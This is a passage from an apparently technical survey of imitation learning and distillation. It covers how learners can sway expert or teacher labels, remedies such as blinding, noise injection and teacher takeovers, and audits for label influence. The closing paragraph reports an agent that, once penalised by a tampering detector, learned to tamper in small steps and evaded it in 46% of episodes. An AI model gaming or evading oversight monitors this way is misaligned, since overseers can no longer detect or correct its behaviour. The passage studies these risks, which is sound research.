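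Hiding the learner's identity keeps its reputation from affecting the expert's labels. An expert who sees anonymous clips from people and several learners has less reason to judge one driver more leniently. This also makes Cohen and colleagues' fairness condition more plausible, because the expert can respond only to what the driver did. The expert may still identify a learner that has a recognizable style.

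Blinding can hide evidence that the expert needs, such as the swerving that reveals an icy road. One solution is to supply the evidence in another form, such as a wheel-slip reading, and leave out the driving record. The expert's view should also match the inputs of the deployed policy where possible. In the four-door example, a teacher who didn't know which door held the reward would have entered the code, and the student could have copied that. But if the policy can use the last ten seconds of driving, hiding that record from the expert wastes information.

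Shuffling deals with influence that builds up over a session. If an expert sees clips from ten learners in random order, only about a tenth of the clips they have just watched come from the learner they are now labeling. Bad driving by one learner then affects the labels of all ten about equally. Shuffling protects less well if the learners are nearly identical, because they may all become erratic in the same round. Including a fixed share of human driving and clips from early rounds keeps the mix more stable. Repeating old clips also reveals drift in the expert's standards, but it requires extra labels. Shuffling also makes it harder for the expert to follow each drive, and it delays training until all the runs are finished.

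The learner's record can't influence a second expert who sees only the state. Labeling every state twice doubles the work, so a developer might send only a random tenth of the states to the second expert. Two people often disagree for ordinary reasons, so a single disagreement shows little. A difference between the two experts' labels is more informative if it grows when the learner has behaved badly.

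No published study appears to have measured how much these four procedures change action labels. The case for them rests on the causal paths they block and on the experiments with ratings and displayed suggestions described earlier.

### Letting the expert or injected noise choose the states

Behavior cloning removes the learner's influence completely but brings back covariate shift. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reduces the shift without letting the learner drive. The expert drives while a program adds random noise to the commands. The noise pushes the car off course and the expert steers back, so the demonstrations include recoveries. The dataset records the expert's intended command, not the noisy one.

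DART sets the noise to resemble the learner's own errors. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) gives the bound behind this choice:

- covariate shift ≤ T × √(½ × KL(learner's runs ‖ noisy expert's runs))

Here the covariate shift is the difference in expected loss between the two kinds of run, and T is the number of steps. With T = 50 and a divergence of 0.02, the bound is 50 × √0.01 = 5. If a deterministic expert drives without noise, any run in which the learner deviates has probability zero under the expert, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Adding noise to the expert's commands makes such runs possible. For Gaussian noise centered on the expert's command, the best variance is the average squared difference between the learner's commands and the expert's. If they typically differ by 3 degrees of steering, the noise should have a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

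In a simulated humanoid task, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When people taught a robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better on average than behavior cloning. That comparison doesn't show whether noise gives better human labels than DAgger.

Random noise only roughly imitates the learner's mistakes. A learner that always steers 3 degrees too far left accumulates 300 degrees of error in 100 steps if nobody corrects it. Independent noise of the same size typically accumulates about 30 degrees, because errors to the left and right mostly cancel. The demonstrations may therefore miss the states that a consistent error leads to. The learner also still has a small influence on the labels, because its errors set the noise level and heavy steering noise may tire the expert.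 But it can't choose a particular state or show the expert a particular action.

The conservative imitator described earlier also leaves some choices to the expert, but only those where its candidate models disagree.

### Remedies for model teachers

A language-model teacher has to read the student's text, so it can't be blinded to that text. The remedies shorten the text, replace part of it, or make the teacher less sensitive to it.

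Gui and colleagues add up the teacher's average log-probability for each turn of a conversation and stop the run when the total falls below a threshold. This only approximates stopping at the first error. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a conversation averaging −0.5 per turn crosses a threshold of −2 on its fifth turn even if every turn is correct. But a repetition loop could continue for a long time, because the teacher assigns it high probability. The method also saves openings that the teacher rated highly and restarts later runs from them, so that the learner still gets practice on later turns.

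In *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher briefly takes over from the student when the teacher's most likely next word is one of 13 words, such as "Wait" or "However", and none of the student's five most likely words is on that list. The teacher writes its word and three short paragraphs, then the student resumes. The run ends after a second takeover. This resembles the mixing weight β in DAgger, except that the teacher takes control where it would change direction instead of at random. The method can't help when the teacher accepts the student's error, because nothing then triggers a takeover.

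The third remedy changes the teacher. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut student solutions at random points and had the teacher finish them. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers whether the teacher followed the student's reasoning or abandoned it. They then froze the teacher and ran ordinary on-policy distillation.

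| Remedy | Student and test | Standard distillation | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when teacher's probabilities fall | 4B, retail tasks | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Stop, then restart from good openings | 4B, retail tasks | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| Stop at the first handover point | 1.7B, math | 41.2% | 43.5% |
| Up to two teacher takeovers | 1.7B, math | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| Up to two teacher takeovers | 0.6B, math | 28.0% | 31.0% |
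| Train a 4B teacher on student openings | 4B, math | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| Train a 7B teacher on student openings | 1.5B, math | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Train a 1.5B teacher on student openings | 1.5B, math | 42.0% | 42.8% |

The three groups used different students and tests, so their gains are not directly comparable. In the retail tasks, stopping alone reduced accuracy, and a stricter threshold of −1 lowered the score to 36.8%. With restarts, the score was 47.5% even at that threshold, and each training step was 3.7 times faster, so the main benefit of this remedy is speed.

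For the takeovers, Xu and colleagues separated the effect of stopping from that of the teacher's text. Stopping at the first handover point scored 43.5%, and adding one passage from the teacher before stopping scored 46.3%. Allowing up to four takeovers lowered the score to 44.0%. In a preliminary test on 128 problems, early takeovers raised the accuracy of the finished solutions to 42.0%, while progressively later ones reached 34.0% and 29.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the student's text leads the teacher to continue in the same direction. But a late takeover also leaves earlier mistakes in place for longer, so the result doesn't prove that the teacher defers to the student.

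Training the teacher on student openings made its answers much less dependent on the student's text. Before this training, the 4B teacher solved 61.0% of problems from scratch and 22.4% when it had to continue from the first 90% of a student solution. Afterwards, it solved 54.4% and 47.7%. Its student improved even though the teacher became worse at solving problems alone. That student scored 35.3%, while the student of a control teacher with the same amount of extra training on plain problems scored 32.0%, so the student openings seem to matter. For the 7B teacher, the corresponding scores were 33.2% and 32.4%. Zhang and colleagues report single training runs and warn against reading much into the smallest gains.

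This remedy also gives the student a new, slower form of influence, because its text now helps train its teacher. Rewarding the teacher for correct answers instead of agreement with the student limits this risk. The openings also go out of date as the student improves. A second round of training both models, with fresh openings, raised the 4B student from 35.3% to 36.6%, though some of that gain may come from the additional training.

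The teacher can also rewrite the whole solution before distillation. Jiang and colleagues report that this raised a 4B student's math average by 2.1 points over standard distillation. When Xu and colleagues tried the method on their 1.7B student, it scored 30.7%, compared with 41.2% from standard distillation. They noticed that the rewritten solutions often contained visible traces of rewriting. The two groups used different teachers and training problems, so it is unclear when rewriting helps.

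### An audit with two histories

A developer can test directly whether a learner influences its labels by showing experts the same state after two different histories.

1. Choose states that the learner often reaches and where the right action is open to judgment.
2. Produce two histories that end in exactly the same state, such as smooth and erratic driving up to a fixed distance behind a truck. A simulator can set the final state directly. With recordings, an editor can put different lead-ins before the same final clip.
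3. Make sure that task-relevant facts, such as a dry road, are clear in both versions.
4. Assign experts to the histories at random, and ask each expert only once about a given state.
5. Compare the named actions state by state.

Suppose experts answer "brake" 62% of the time after erratic driving and 50% after smooth driving, with 400 labels in each group. The 12-point gap has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/400) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

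That calculation treats the labels as independent. If 20 experts in each arm gave 20 labels each, some of the gap could reflect which arm happened to get more cautious experts. With a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same expert, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 and the standard error rises to about 5.9 points, so the interval barely excludes zero. Spreading the same number of labels across more experts would give a more precise estimate. Detecting a smaller gap would also take more data. The audit would need about 1,600 independent labels per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level.

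Similar audits are easy to run when the teacher is a model. In the retail tasks, for example, researchers could take a clumsy conversation and a clean one that leave a customer's order in the same condition, then compare the teacher's probabilities for the next action after each. They would have to check that both conversations gave the teacher the same relevant facts.

A 12-point gap in a randomized audit establishes label influence, because the histories differ only in the learner's behavior and were randomly assigned to experts. It doesn't establish steering, because the experimenter chose the histories and the same gap would appear whether training rewarded, ignored or punished erratic driving. The gap also doesn't show how far the labels move in practice, which depends on how much the share of erratic arrivals changes between rounds.

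To test for steering, the developer would have to track how often erratic arrivals occur in each round in two groups of learners. Both groups start from the same policies and train in the same way, and the audited experts watch and label all their runs. The first group trains on these labels, while the second trains on labels from separate experts who see only the state, so unsettling the audited experts doesn't affect its training. If erratic arrivals rise from 20% to 50% over five rounds in the first group but stay near 20% in the second, training on influenceable labels has made the behavior more common.

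However, the blinded labels may also differ in content, which could teach smoother driving. Training a third group on the audited experts' labels, with the credit for later agreement removed, can test this. If the rise disappears there too, the reward for making experts predictable is the likely cause. If all three groups become more erratic at the same rate, the influence is probably accidental. Each group needs several independently trained learners, because even thousands of labels from one learner come from a single course of training. Repeating the two-history audit in later rounds would show whether the experts' sensitivity has also changed.

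Audit results should not become a training penalty. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector caught every tampering episode when tested on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system.
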